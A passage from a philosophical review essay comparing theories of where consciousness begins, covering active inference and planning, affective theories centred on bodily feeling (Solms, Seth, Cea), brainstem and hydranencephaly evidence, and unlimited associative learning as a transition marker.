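A defender could reply that no theory has explained why any physical process feels like something. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) separates that problem from the "mapping problem" of finding out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Friston's proposal could answer the mapping problem, but it would then need evidence that experience comes and goes with the ability to plan.

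Redefining the words would not provide that evidence. *Conscious active inference I* treats "conscious" and "sentient" as synonyms and says that conscious agents, unlike unconscious processes, can use possible futures to guide present beliefs and behaviour. If "conscious" just means having this ability, the fifth step is true by definition, but it no longer implies that planners feel anything.

### Experience without planning

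Someone lying awake with toothache, who has already taken all the painkillers they can, does not seem to need a plan to feel pain. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) reviews evidence that pain depends partly on inference. For example, patients get considerably more relief from a painkiller when they know they are receiving it than when doctors give it covertly. This suggests that expectations affect pain, but expecting relief is not the same as comparing possible actions.

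Absorbed perception raises the same problem. A person listening closely to music may have no thought of what to do next. People also describe losing themselves in demanding activities, a state called flow. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, 2024) offers an active inference account of this state.

One reply is that a creature can be conscious without planning at that moment, as long as it is able to plan. The person with toothache could plan a trip to the dentist, and the listener could plan to leave. This answers the objection for adult humans, but it doesn't explain why pain should depend on an unused ability. It also makes the proposal hard to test in people, because nearly everyone who can tell us about their pain can also plan.

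Another reply is that perception involves more planning than it seems to. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image and people usually see one for a few seconds, then the other. In the model, attending to one image provides precise information about it while uncertainty about the other grows. Eventually the neglected image offers more information, and attention switches. The model therefore selects what to attend to by expected free energy, even though the viewer may not feel that they are choosing.

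This model explains why the switches slow down when another task distracts the viewer. It also predicts that rewarding people for seeing one image will make it dominate, and that lowering that image's contrast will offset the effect. If ordinary looking and listening involve choices like these, absorbed perception is no longer a clear case of experience without planning. But this planning may be so brief and automatic that many simple animals could do it.

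### Beliefs that could guide a choice

Whyte and colleagues review active inference models of experiments on consciousness and ask what the models have in common, rather than arguing from what an agent needs to persist. Whyte's co-authors include Friston, as well as Corcoran and Hohwy, who helped write the criterion for cognition.

They conclude that what a person experiences corresponds to the brain's current estimate of the state of the world, the body or the brain itself. Many such estimates are unconscious. An estimate becomes conscious when it could inform a choice between policies. To inform a choice, it must last longer than the rapid changes in sensory input and be precise enough to distinguish one possibility from another. For example, the light reaching the eye from a rose changes constantly, but once the brain settles on "rose", the person can choose to pick the flower, name it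 or ignore it.

Whyte and colleagues stress that the estimate only has to be able to inform a choice. They regard this capacity as necessary and sufficient for an experience in humans and in animals with similar brains, and are agnostic about very different systems. So on their view, a person who isn't planning anything can still have an experience, but only if they have an estimate that planning could use.

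A weakness of this approach is that researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them. Saying "I saw it" rather than "I didn't" is a choice between actions, so a model of the experiment has to include that choice, whatever consciousness turns out to be. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this part of their theory from the kinds of model needed to reproduce the experiments.

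Some experiments avoid the problem by not asking for a report. Whyte and others simulated one of these experiments in a 2022 model. When the simulated agent didn't have to report, activity at the model's higher level fell, and a late brain response called the P3b disappeared, as it does in real experiments. The higher-level estimate was still strong enough that the agent would almost always have reported the stimulus if asked. This suggests that experience doesn't require making a report. But Whyte and others decided which estimates counted as visible by how often the agent reported them in other runs, so the model can't be used to detect an experience that could never guide a report.

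The theory predicts that if two stimuli affect the eye equally, the one a person is about to look at will enter consciousness sooner. Whyte and colleagues say that two leading rivals, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, do not predict this, because neither gives action an explicit role.

### Planning without awareness

People move their eyes several times a second and seldom notice deciding where to look. If each movement is a small plan, much planning is unconscious. Whyte and colleagues even describe a model that selects a policy for the heartbeat, which speeds up when the agent sees an arousing picture.

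Automatic eye movements are less of a problem for Friston than they seem, because his claim is about which systems are conscious, and a person who moves their eyes automatically is still conscious. But they weaken the reason for linking planning to experience. If a person can plan without experiencing it, an animal that experiences nothing could presumably plan too.

Whyte and colleagues have a better answer. They claim consciousness only for the estimates available to guide the choice, not for the choosing itself. A person may not notice deciding to look at a cup but still sees the cup. In the heartbeat model, the person also sees the picture that guides the choice.

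Some very simple simulated agents also plan, including the one that learned Pong. Taken literally, Friston's proposal would make that agent conscious. Wiese and Friston argue that the free energy principle bears on the difference between being a conscious system and merely simulating one. If the Pong agent is merely simulating one, planning is not sufficient for consciousness, and how the system is built must also matter.

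### Whether a matter of degree can give a threshold

Agents differ in how many steps ahead they look and how many actions they compare. Friston accepts that consciousness varies with this depth. He suggests that our models become deeper when we wake and shallower when we sleep, and that we lose consciousness when they become as shallow as a virus's.

Whyte and colleagues simulated part of this by making the slower level of a model less certain about how events follow one another. The model stopped producing a late response to changes in a long pattern of tones but still responded to a single odd tone, as sleeping people do. They note that this doesn't explain why sleepers lose consciousness. The late response also disappears in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. They suggest that the slower level is cut off in non-REM sleep, whereas in REM sleep it stays connected but moves erratically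 between states, which would explain why dreams are so strange.

Depth of planning also seems a poor guide to how much someone experiences. A chess player thinking ten moves ahead isn't obviously more conscious than someone who has just burned a hand. Friston could say that depth determines only whether there is any experience, but then he would need to say how deep planning must be for experience to begin.

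*What Is Consciousness?* (Cooke, 2021) argues that theories on which consciousness arose during evolution have no principled place to draw the line between conscious and unconscious systems. One response is that the line is vague. Cooke describes Markovian monism, developed by Friston and others, as a view on which some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. He objects that this doesn't tell us which systems are conscious or why. It is also hard to imagine a borderline case of there being something it is like to be a creature, though that may be a limit of our imagination.

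Alternatively, the line could fall at the first step, where a creature represents the outcome of at least one action it might not take. That threshold is fairly clear but very low, since even the simulated bacterium that scored running against tumbling would pass it.

Cooke prefers to draw the line at life. On his "living mirror" theory, every living thing is conscious because it must treat the world as being a certain way to survive. He thinks the origin of life was a dramatic enough change to explain the appearance of consciousness. But viruses are hard to classify as living or non-living, so his line has borderline cases too.

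### Evaluating one's own plans

Deane also starts from active inference, but attributes experience to "subjective valuation" rather than to the selection of actions by expected free energy. Subjective valuation is a system's estimate of how reliable its own model of action is. Suppose a musician practises a difficult piece and improves more slowly than expected. Her confidence in the plan falls, which she feels as frustration, and she switches to an easier piece. On this account, an agent that chose the best available plan without estimating how far to trust its planning would not be conscious.

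On Deane's view, planning is therefore not sufficient for consciousness, though it seems necessary in a loose sense, because there must be some model of action to evaluate. He thinks the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is probably not conscious. When hungry, it searches at random, while a hungry rodent returns to where it has found food before.

His account has to explain reports of experience without a self, such as "There was no me" from users of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT. Cooke regards such states as a problem for Friston, who holds that consciousness requires self-consciousness. Deane suggests that psychedelics make the results of a person's actions, including mental ones, so unpredictable that the brain stops treating itself as their cause. The sense of self disappears, but the brain still evaluates how well things are going, which is why the experience can be blissful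 or terrifying. Deane adds that if this evaluation doesn't count as self-consciousness, his theory doesn't require self-consciousness and the objection doesn't apply to it.

Friston can't use that last reply without giving up his own claim. The evidence is also awkward for Deane, who quotes one person's report that sensory input "was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". If that report is accurate, the person had an experience without the evaluation that is supposed to produce it. Memories of such states may well be unreliable. But if Deane is right that feeling survives when the sense of being an agent is gone, his explanation fits at least as well with the view that consciousness begins with feeling.

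### A model that represents its own modelling

In *A beautiful loop* (2025), Ruben Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed a different theory. Laukkonen, in *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview, explains its three conditions:

- The system produces a single model of reality that includes its body, surroundings and memories.
- Possible interpretations of what it senses compete to enter this model. An interpretation wins if the system has high confidence in it and it fits with the rest of the model.
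- The model feeds back into the process that produced it, so that it comes to contain information about itself. An extra part of the system tracks how much confidence the system places in each level of its own model.

The third condition is meant to explain why we know that we perceive things. Someone who sees a figure in fog, for instance, is also aware of seeing it, and of seeing it poorly. The theory's term for this is "epistemic depth". *Awareness of being* describes it as a matter of degree, so the problem of finding a threshold could arise here too.

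*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that the three conditions are jointly necessary, and none of them mentions planning. As stated, the theory does not make planning sufficient for consciousness, because an agent could compare actions without representing its own modelling. Nor does it make planning necessary, because a meditator who had stopped considering what to do might still meet all three conditions. Friston is an author of both proposals, so this looks like a change of mind. However, the theory may presuppose the ability to plan, because in active inference a single model guides both perception and action.

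As evidence for the loop, Laukkonen points out that communication between brain regions breaks down under anaesthetics such as propofol, and when experienced meditators deliberately lose consciousness. This fits his theory, but it also fits other theories in which consciousness depends on sharing information widely across the brain. He accepts that the loop is the hardest condition to test and suggests researchers might eventually use brain stimulation to alter it directly.

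It may also be unclear whether a given system has such a loop. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* notes that a generative model is partly the modeller's choice, which was also the problem with describing a steam governor as making inferences. It suggests changing the beliefs that the model attributes to the system and checking whether the system's behaviour changes as the model predicts. A recording that replayed a conscious system's behaviour would fail this test. Nobody yet knows whether any system passes it at the level of beliefs, where the theory applies.

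The loop may explain how a system could represent that it perceives something, but the theory doesn't show why that representation should be felt. It also isn't obvious that every experience involves knowing that one is having it. A newborn baby with colic seems to be in pain, whether or not it represents itself as having a model of the world.

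## The case for placing consciousness at bodily feeling

Most people would say a baby with colic feels something, even though it has no plan. Several researchers therefore look for the beginning of consciousness in hunger, pain, breathlessness and other feelings about the state of the body. Within active inference, Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, has developed a detailed version of this view, partly with Friston.

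Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, objects that researchers have treated vision as the model case of consciousness. People can perceive and learn without being aware of it, so a complete account of vision would still not explain why some of it is conscious. Feeling looks like a better place to start, because nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. This follows from the meaning of the word, but it doesn't show which brain processes are feelings. A signal that made an animal search for food would serve much of the same function as hunger whether or not the animal felt it, so Solms also needs an argument about what feeling is for.

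### Needs that cannot be added together

An animal has to keep its temperature, oxygen, water and energy within limits. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal in a burning building. Suppose its need to cool down and its need to breathe are each 8 out of 10. If these were amounts of the same thing, its total need would be 16 out of 20, and it could halve the total by moving to a cool room full of smoke, where it would suffocate. The animal must therefore treat its needs as separate categories and satisfy each of them.

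An animal must rank its needs, because it can't eat and sleep at once. The right ranking changes with circumstances. A lecturer with a full bladder usually notices it when the lecture ends and they can do something about it, though they will notice sooner and interrupt the lecture if the need is urgent enough.

Most of the time, reflexes and instincts are enough. An overheated mammal pants, and a mammal short of air breathes faster. But in a burning building, breathing faster only brings in more smoke. Solms accepts that evolution could conceivably supply a rule for every predictable situation, however unwieldy the rules became, but those rules would not help in a situation that nothing had prepared the animal for. Animals with only reflexes would act more or less at random, and only the lucky ones would survive.

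An animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether its actions are making things better or worse, and change what it does in time. Solms proposes that growing uncertainty about a need feels unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty feels pleasant. Whether the animal feels breathless or thirsty depends on which need takes priority.

He expresses changes in uncertainty with a quantity called precision, an estimate of how reliable a signal is (one divided by its variance). For a single prediction error *e* with precision *ω*, his formula for free energy is:

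*F* = ½(*ωe*² − ln *ω*)

Free energy is lowest when *ω* = 1/*e*², where *ω* is precision and *e* is error. An error of 0.5 therefore gives a precision of 4, and an error of 2 gives 0.25. An animal whose efforts keep failing becomes less confident, and Solms identifies affect, or feeling, with this adjustment of precision.

However, the formula alone doesn't put the needs in the right order. Multiplying each error by its precision gives 2 for the small error and 0.5 for the large one, so a suffocating animal would give less weight to its lack of air than to a slight chill. Solms adds that an animal inherits its most basic expectations about its body and that experience cannot override them. Suffocation can then come first, but that ranking depends heavily on the extra assumption.

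### Whether the signal has to be felt

Solms and colleagues argue that a state with this role must be a feeling. It is subjective, because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal itself. It has a distinct quality, because overheating and suffocation differ in kind. It also stands out, because the animal prioritises some needs over others.

The step about quality uses the word in two senses, a difference in kind and a felt character. Height and weight also differ in kind, as Solms and colleagues point out, but a medical record that lists them in separate columns doesn't feel either one. A car can have separate warning lights for fuel and engine temperature, and flash the more urgent one. A defender could reply that the car has nothing at stake, but then feeling would depend on having something at stake, and separate categories would not be enough.

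In 2019 Solms accepted that unfelt signals could conceivably do the same job as feelings, but replied that vertebrates use legs even though animals could conceivably get about without them. This is a fair reply if the question is what feeling does in vertebrates. But it also means that a similar ranking process in something very unlike a vertebrate would not be enough to show that it feels. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) had made the stronger claim that its conditions were sufficient for attributing feeling.

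### Thermostats and bacteria

Solms does not believe that thermostats are conscious, and his theory explains why. A thermostat regulates one variable, so it has nothing to rank, and it follows the same rule in every situation. Ashby's homeostat comes closer because it keeps four variables within bounds and tries new connections when the old ones fail. But it doesn't give any variable priority over the others. Like the trapped animals, it acts at random, and it can't detect whether a new setting is improving matters until a magnet goes out of bounds.

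Bacteria are harder to exclude. Solms says that not all living things are conscious, but *E. coli* has several needs, can only run or tumble, and registers whether conditions are getting better or worse. However, it seems unable to keep its needs separate when it chooses where to swim. Signals from different receptors all act on the enzyme CheA, so an improvement in one chemical can offset a decline in another. The animal in the fire would die if it combined its needs this way. Different genes in the cell also respond to different conditions, but these responses follow inherited rules, which Solms would class as automatic.

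Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that would extend feeling to bacteria. Lane suggests that feeling has a physical basis in the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which metabolism maintains and which reflects how well the cell is doing in its surroundings. This voltage would count against the cell on Solms's account, because it combines everything into one reading and Solms's argument depends on keeping the readings separate.

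Solms also thinks the change from unconscious to conscious regulation was gradual, so he has the same difficulty as Friston in saying where experience begins.

### Perceiving the body in order to control it

The neuroscientist Seth approaches feeling through perception. *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018) explains the experience of being a body in terms of instrumental interoceptive inference. Interoception is perception of the body from within, such as sensing a heartbeat or a full stomach. The inference is instrumental because the brain makes its predictions more to control the body than to find out what state it is in.

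Seth illustrates the difference in *We Are Beast Machines* (2021), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. Someone looking at a coffee cup perceives a solid object because the brain is predicting what is there. Good cricket fielders, by contrast, run for a catch so that the angle at which they look up at the ball keeps increasing, but more and more slowly. This brings them to the ball without their working out where it will land. Seth suggests that they perceive something like how catchable the ball is.

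He thinks emotions are similar. Fear of an approaching bear is a perception of the body in the bear's presence, and it sets off actions that should keep the body within its limits. Some are movements, such as running, and others are internal, such as a faster heartbeat. Seth and Friston (2016) propose in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* that, for the internal ones, the brain predicts the new bodily state and reflexes bring it about.

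This would explain why fear feels like things going badly, rather than like an object with a shape and a far side, such as a cup. According to the highlights of *Being a Beast Machine*, reprinted by Bownds (2018), the theory also explains why our sense of being a body is stable. If the brain uses expectations about the body as targets, it makes sense that it would hold them steady.

The contrast between fear and seeing a cup is persuasive, but it explains how two experiences differ and assumes that both are experiences. A robot could catch a ball by the fielder's rule, and that would give us no reason to think it experienced anything.

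### Whether being alive matters

Seth holds that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism and distinguishes two claims within it. The first is that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living organisms that maintain themselves. The second is that consciousness depends in some stronger way on living material.

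Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A robot that predicted and controlled its own temperature and battery charge would regulate itself much as Seth and Tsakiris describe, without being alive. If regulation explains what fear is like, such a robot might be able to feel afraid. Solms and colleagues think even a program could meet their conditions.

Seth's case for the second claim draws on autopoiesis, or self-production, which Nave treats as a condition of agency. Seth argues that in living things there is no clear line between the material and what it does. For example, some of neurons' apparently spontaneous firing may prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside them. If so, it may be hard to copy what neurons do without also copying their material. But that doesn't show that a neuron's self-maintenance contributes to experience.

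He also suggests that metabolism and perception minimise what is in some physical sense the same free energy, though he notes that researchers dispute this. One link is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. This sets a minimum energy for inference, but the same principle applies to a laptop, and the energy an inference uses is distinct from the inference itself.

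Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, makes the related objection that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it isn't always clear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Seth leaves open which living things are conscious, suggesting only that some may not need to combine many kinds of signals about their bodies and surroundings to survive.

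### Regulation that nobody feels

When a person stands up, their blood pressure rises briefly, which keeps them from fainting. Seth gives this as an example of allostasis. People don't normally feel the rise, so preparing the body for a need is not enough to produce a feeling.

Solms can explain this case, because he thinks feeling is for situations in which reflexes fail, and standing up is predictable enough for a reflex to handle. But blood pressure can stay dangerously high for years without the person feeling anything, even though regulation has failed. Solms could reply that a feeling would have been useless to our ancestors, because no voluntary action available to them would have reliably lowered their blood pressure. The full bladder example fits this reply, because that feeling also depends partly on an opportunity to act.

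The reply ties feeling closely to choosing what to do. Seth (2016) had objected to a similar focus on voluntary movement, arguing that it neglects how the regulation of internal organs contributes to the sense of self. But much of that regulation is not felt.

Blood pressure is a bigger problem for Seth and Tsakiris. The brain seems to control it by predicting the body's state, yet people usually don't feel this happening, so this kind of inference can't be sufficient for experience. Being alive isn't the missing condition either, since the tissue is just as alive when regulation goes unfelt. This doesn't refute either of Seth's claims, because the first is about what experiences are like and the second says only that life is necessary for experience. But neither claim explains why people feel some regulation and not the rest.

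Ignacio Cea takes up this problem in *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), published in the journal Adaptive Behavior. In dreamless sleep, the nervous system goes on anticipating the body's needs although the sleeper feels nothing. The paper therefore divides instrumental interoceptive inference into an unconscious kind and a conscious kind. It suggests that the conscious kind may have two additional features:

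- The brain adjusts the precision of bodily prediction errors in real time, to suit the context.
- The brain has a model of the self with temporal and counterfactual depth, which allows simple behaviour directed at the future.

Suppose a sleeper gets cold. Unconscious regulation might narrow the blood vessels in the skin. Someone awake could also give the cold more weight than a slight hunger, and consider whether to fetch a blanket or light a fire. On Cea's proposal, feeling would accompany this second kind of control.

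The first feature is close to Solms's theory and the second is close to Friston's, so testing them separately would help. If the reflexes that control blood pressure adjusted their precision to the context during dreamless sleep, the first feature would not be enough for consciousness. If someone too drowsy to consider alternatives still felt cold, the second might not be necessary.

### Brains with little cortex

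Some of the evidence that feeling came first concerns the brainstem, which controls breathing, heartbeat and other basic functions. If the brainstem can generate feelings without the cortex, the brain's outer layer, feeling may not need the elaborate planning that the human cortex supports.

Small injuries to the brainstem can eliminate consciousness. According to Solms, the smallest that cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of neurons that help monitor the body. By contrast, when nineteenth-century experimenters removed the whole cortex from animals, the animals lost their memories but did not fall into a coma. In later experiments, mammals without a cortex still pursued goals and were unusually emotional.

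Damage to parts of the brainstem could cause coma even if those parts don't produce experience, just as a blown main fuse darkens a house though the fuse wasn't producing the light. The neuroscientist Christof Koch holds that these parts enable consciousness without providing its contents. Solms replies that electrically stimulating the upper brainstem can produce strong feelings, which patients describe. In one case it caused sudden, severe depression. But those patients had a cortex, which may have contributed to what they felt.

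Children with hydranencephaly therefore provide an important test. Fluid fills the space where their cortex would normally be, and often only the brainstem and thalamus remain. *Unveiling what is absent within* reports that the condition occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births and that most of these children die within weeks or months, though survival past age five is becoming more common.

In 1999 Shewmon and colleagues assessed four such children and found all of them conscious. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker later read more than 26,000 emails from a support group for their families and carers, and spent a week with five of the families. In his account, which Solms quotes at length, the children laughed, cried and arched their backs in response to events, and they preferred particular toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys. They also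 had absence seizures, brief lapses in consciousness that their parents easily recognised. Merker considers these lapses weighty evidence that the children were otherwise conscious, presumably because a child who was never conscious could not lose consciousness.

These observations make it hard to argue that the children are awake but feel nothing. They are weaker evidence that the brainstem produces the feelings by itself. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that some cortex remained, including part of the frontal lobe, which might have produced the feelings. When a brain grows without most of its cortex, the remaining parts may also take on unusual roles. Solms himself points out that the right half of the brain can take over from the left if surgeons remove the left early enough.

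*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) describes an interview with an adult patient in whom an infection had destroyed both sides of the insula, a region of the cortex that processes signals from the body. The patient reported having a sense of self and, when asked to suppose that their mind was someone else's, asked when the transplant had been. This counts against the view that a felt self depends on the insula, but other parts of the cortex could still have supported the patient's sense of self. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* reviews imaging studies that give the cortex a fundamental role in consciousness, though as part of a process that no single area carries out.

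Even if the brainstem can support feeling, it doesn't follow that feeling came before planning. A child who presses a switch to start a toy may be acting from habit, or may press it because they expect the toy to start. Mammals that pursue goals without a cortex could also be doing either. These cases suggest that feeling needs little cortex, but they don't show that it can occur without simple forms of planning.

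### Whether feeling already requires planning

Under Solms's own theory, animals that feel have a good deal of foresight. In 2019 he wrote that choosing the best action requires a model that predicts the consequences of possible actions. Solms and colleagues add that an organism must eventually compare policies by a single score, expected free energy, though its model keeps its needs separate. An animal that did this would meet Corcoran and colleagues' criterion for cognition. Feeling would then begin no lower in the ranking than planning, and Solms would differ from Friston mainly over which part of the process matters for experience.

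The burning building example suggests a simpler account, in which a trapped animal only has to register that things are getting worse and try something else. This requires a short memory but no forecast, and *E. coli* has such a memory. If feeling is just a signal that things are getting better or worse, it is hard to explain why bacteria don't have it. Requiring feeling to depend on comparing policies would exclude bacteria, but it would also exclude any animal that suffers without being able to plan.

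An animal in between could keep hunger and thirst separate and act on whichever was further out of bounds, with the sight of food temporarily increasing its hunger. It would rank its needs according to the situation without predicting what any action would do.

In Seth's essay, emotions such as hope and panic depend on predictions about how different actions would affect the body. He also describes a more basic, formless experience of simply being alive, which involves predicting the body's present and future condition but need not involve comparing actions. Cea, by contrast, suggests that even the basic feeling of being a body may require a counterfactual model of the self.

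Experiments on rats without a cortex could help to separate ranking needs from planning. If such a rat left a warm nest to find food only when it was very hungry, that would suggest it was weighing one need against another. Experimenters could then adapt the test for planning in peas by training the rat to press a lever for a food, then pairing that food with nausea away from the lever. If the rat still pressed the lever as often as before, that would be evidence that it could rank its needs without planning, but not that it felt them.

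## Unlimited associative learning as a different marker

Experimenters can't directly observe whether a rat feels hungry, so the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have looked for a kind of learning that only a conscious animal could do. They call it unlimited associative learning and argued for it in their 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*.

### A method from the study of life

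Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most would accept that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, stored information, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. Gánti looked for one capacity that would require all of these, and proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call such a capacity a transition marker, because finding it is evidence that the transition to life is complete. Viruses also have unlimited heredity, but they need living hosts, so they exist only where there is already life.

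Birch and his co-authors then list eight features that they think most researchers would accept as jointly enough for consciousness:

- The brain makes information from the senses, memory and evaluation widely available.
- It binds features into objects, so that the animal perceives a blue box and not just blueness and boxness.
- It attends to some stimuli and excludes others.
- It represents the world and the animal's body.
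- It integrates information over time.
- It evaluates what it represents.
- The animal acts through a body.
- It distinguishes itself from its surroundings.

They don't claim that any of these features is necessary. They also restrict their claim to living organisms, because people might build a machine that learned in an unlimited way without them. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) points out that most of the argument's support comes from existing theories of consciousness, and that evolution is secondary.

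### Limited and unlimited learning

In limited associative learning, an animal links simple stimuli or adjusts reflexes it already has. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) give two examples in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*. The sea slug *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken existing links between stimuli and reflexes. The nematode *C. elegans* can learn about each feature of a stimulus but apparently not about their combination.

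An animal can learn far more if it can learn combinations of features as well as single ones. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells are only 30 features, but they make 1,000 combinations of one colour, one shape and one smell. Adding ten sounds would raise this to 10,000. Learning is called unlimited if no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. Researchers use four kinds of test to look for the components of unlimited learning.

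**New compound stimuli.** Suppose red berries with no smell are bitter, and so are green berries with a sweet smell, but red berries with a sweet smell are good. A bird that gave redness a value of −1 and the sweet smell a value of −1 would add them to get −2 and avoid the good berries most. To pass the test for unlimited associative learning, a bird must learn the value of the combination. The stimulus must also be new, so that the bird has no reflex or earlier association to rely on.

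In trace conditioning, a tone stops a moment before a puff of air hits a rabbit's eye. To learn to blink at the tone, the rabbit must retain some trace of it during the gap.

In second-order conditioning, a dog first learns that a bell signals food. The experimenter then pairs a light with the bell but gives no food. If the dog comes to salivate at the light, it has built one association on another, and it could go on to build long chains of associations.

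**Revaluation.** A rat learns that one lever delivers pellets and another delivers sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it is full. A rat that can revalue outcomes will immediately favour the sugar lever, without first pressing the pellet lever and finding the pellets disappointing.

Bronfman and colleagues' definition required only new compound stimuli and second-order conditioning. Birch and colleagues later added the other two components. They argue that the components form a natural cluster because they share mechanisms. If so, damage that impairs one should impair the others to some extent. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in people, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair second-order conditioning.

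As of 2020, nobody had tested any animal for all the components of unlimited associative learning together, for example with second-order conditioning across a time gap using new compound stimuli. Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute this kind of learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, but they infer this from separate experiments on the components.

Some of those experiments are weak evidence even for one component. *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) discusses octopuses that learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but still approached white ones. Bronfman and colleagues treated this as compound learning. The researchers who studied the circuit found that a simple one-way flow of signals could explain it. An octopus could also tell the balls apart by brightness alone, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned a combination.

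A very simple circuit can solve even the berry problem. It subtracts 1 for redness, subtracts 1 for the smell and adds 3 when both are present, which gives the right answer for all three kinds of berry. The case for the marker therefore depends on the full set of abilities and on the range of things an animal can learn.

### A marker is not a definition

Passing the tests supports the claim that an animal is conscious, but under the theory, failing them leaves the question open. Newborn babies fail because they have not yet stored enough memories to build on. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, nonetheless hold that they are conscious, because they are born with an active brain of the kind that evolved for unlimited associative learning. People with damage to the hippocampus may fail at trace conditioning and still describe what they see.

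Jon Mallatt, a critic of plant consciousness, urged Ginsburg and Jablonka to add a negative marker, such as the absence of internal maps of the body and the world. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) declined in *The learning-consciousness connection*. They say there is no positive evidence that plants are conscious, but they don't rule it out. This caution seems right, though it means the marker can't show where consciousness begins. It gives only a latest date for its origin, which Ginsburg and Jablonka put in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

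Jablonka and Ginsburg don't always keep the marker separate from a definition, since they also say that the processes behind the eight features constitute minimal consciousness. Browning and Veit (2021) observe in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness* that if the processes that enable such learning are consciousness, the learning can't occur without it, by definition. An experiment could then test whether an animal has those processes, but not whether having them feels like anything.

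Other critics doubt that researchers agree about the eight features. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers accept that people have all eight and are conscious, but deny that there is agreement on how far each feature can be simplified before the set is no longer sufficient for consciousness. Birch and colleagues reply that what remains is still sufficient after removing language, rational planning, inner speech and several other human abilities. But this reply restates the disputed claim more than it supports it. *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* argues that the marker is plausible only if its defenders commit to a view of which mechanisms produce consciousness.

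Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, think the list leaves out something essential. On their higher-order theory, a perception is conscious only if the system also represents itself as having it. Birch and colleagues respond with a dilemma about someone who sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If they experience blue, the thought seems unnecessary. If they experience red, experience should be no more detailed than our concepts, yet people can see far more shades than they have concepts for.

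Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, argues that unlimited associative learning fails as a marker even by its proponents' own definition, though she considers it productive for research. She suggests another marker, the ability of an animal to represent itself acting in space and select actions towards a goal. Birch and colleagues, answering her and two similar critics, object that an emphasis on space favours vision, since an animal might experience smells and touch without a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. This is a reasonable reply about space, but it doesn't address goal-directed action, the part of Irvine's proposal closest to planning.

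### Learning without awareness in people

In 2020, Birch and colleagues predicted that if a person doesn't experience a stimulus, they can't use it in any of the kinds of learning that make up the package, though they may still learn from it in simpler ways. Experimenters can test this with masking, for example, in which one picture appears so briefly before another that the viewer doesn't notice the first.

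Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, had found the evidence inconclusive. In a 2014 study by Lipp and colleagues, people came to fear pictures they had not consciously seen, including pictures of wallabies, after the experimenters paired them with electric shocks. In 2018 Scott and colleagues reported that people learned to link spoken names with pictures of professions without being aware of either. Both studies used new compound stimuli, so people may be able to learn about such stimuli unconsciously. Neither study tested second-order conditioning, and Birch knew of no demonstration of it with unnoticed stimuli. He suggested that second-order conditioning might be a marker by itself.

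Trace conditioning has looked like better support for the theory, but Robert Clark and Larry Squire's study of it measured awareness of the relationship between two stimuli, while the prediction concerns awareness of the stimulus itself. They played people a tone and, after a gap, blew a puff of air at their eyes. Only those who noticed that the puff followed the tone, which *In the Blink of an Eye* (2012) calls contingency awareness, learned to blink at the tone. Those who failed to learn had presumably heard the tone too. *Fishnition* (2021) cites evidence of trace conditioning with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state. Some of those patients might have been aware, but the masking result directly contradicts the prediction if it holds up.

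The evidence about revaluation and actions is also mixed. Birch and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people needed awareness to learn quickly that the significance of a cue had changed. However, *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) reports that cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned which of two tones predicted a shock and then learned the reverse. They learned slowly, though, and the marker requires rapid change. In 2008 Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn which action to take from cues they had not noticed, but *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022) found no such learning. People's hearts slowed after a mistake only if they had consciously perceived the stimuli.

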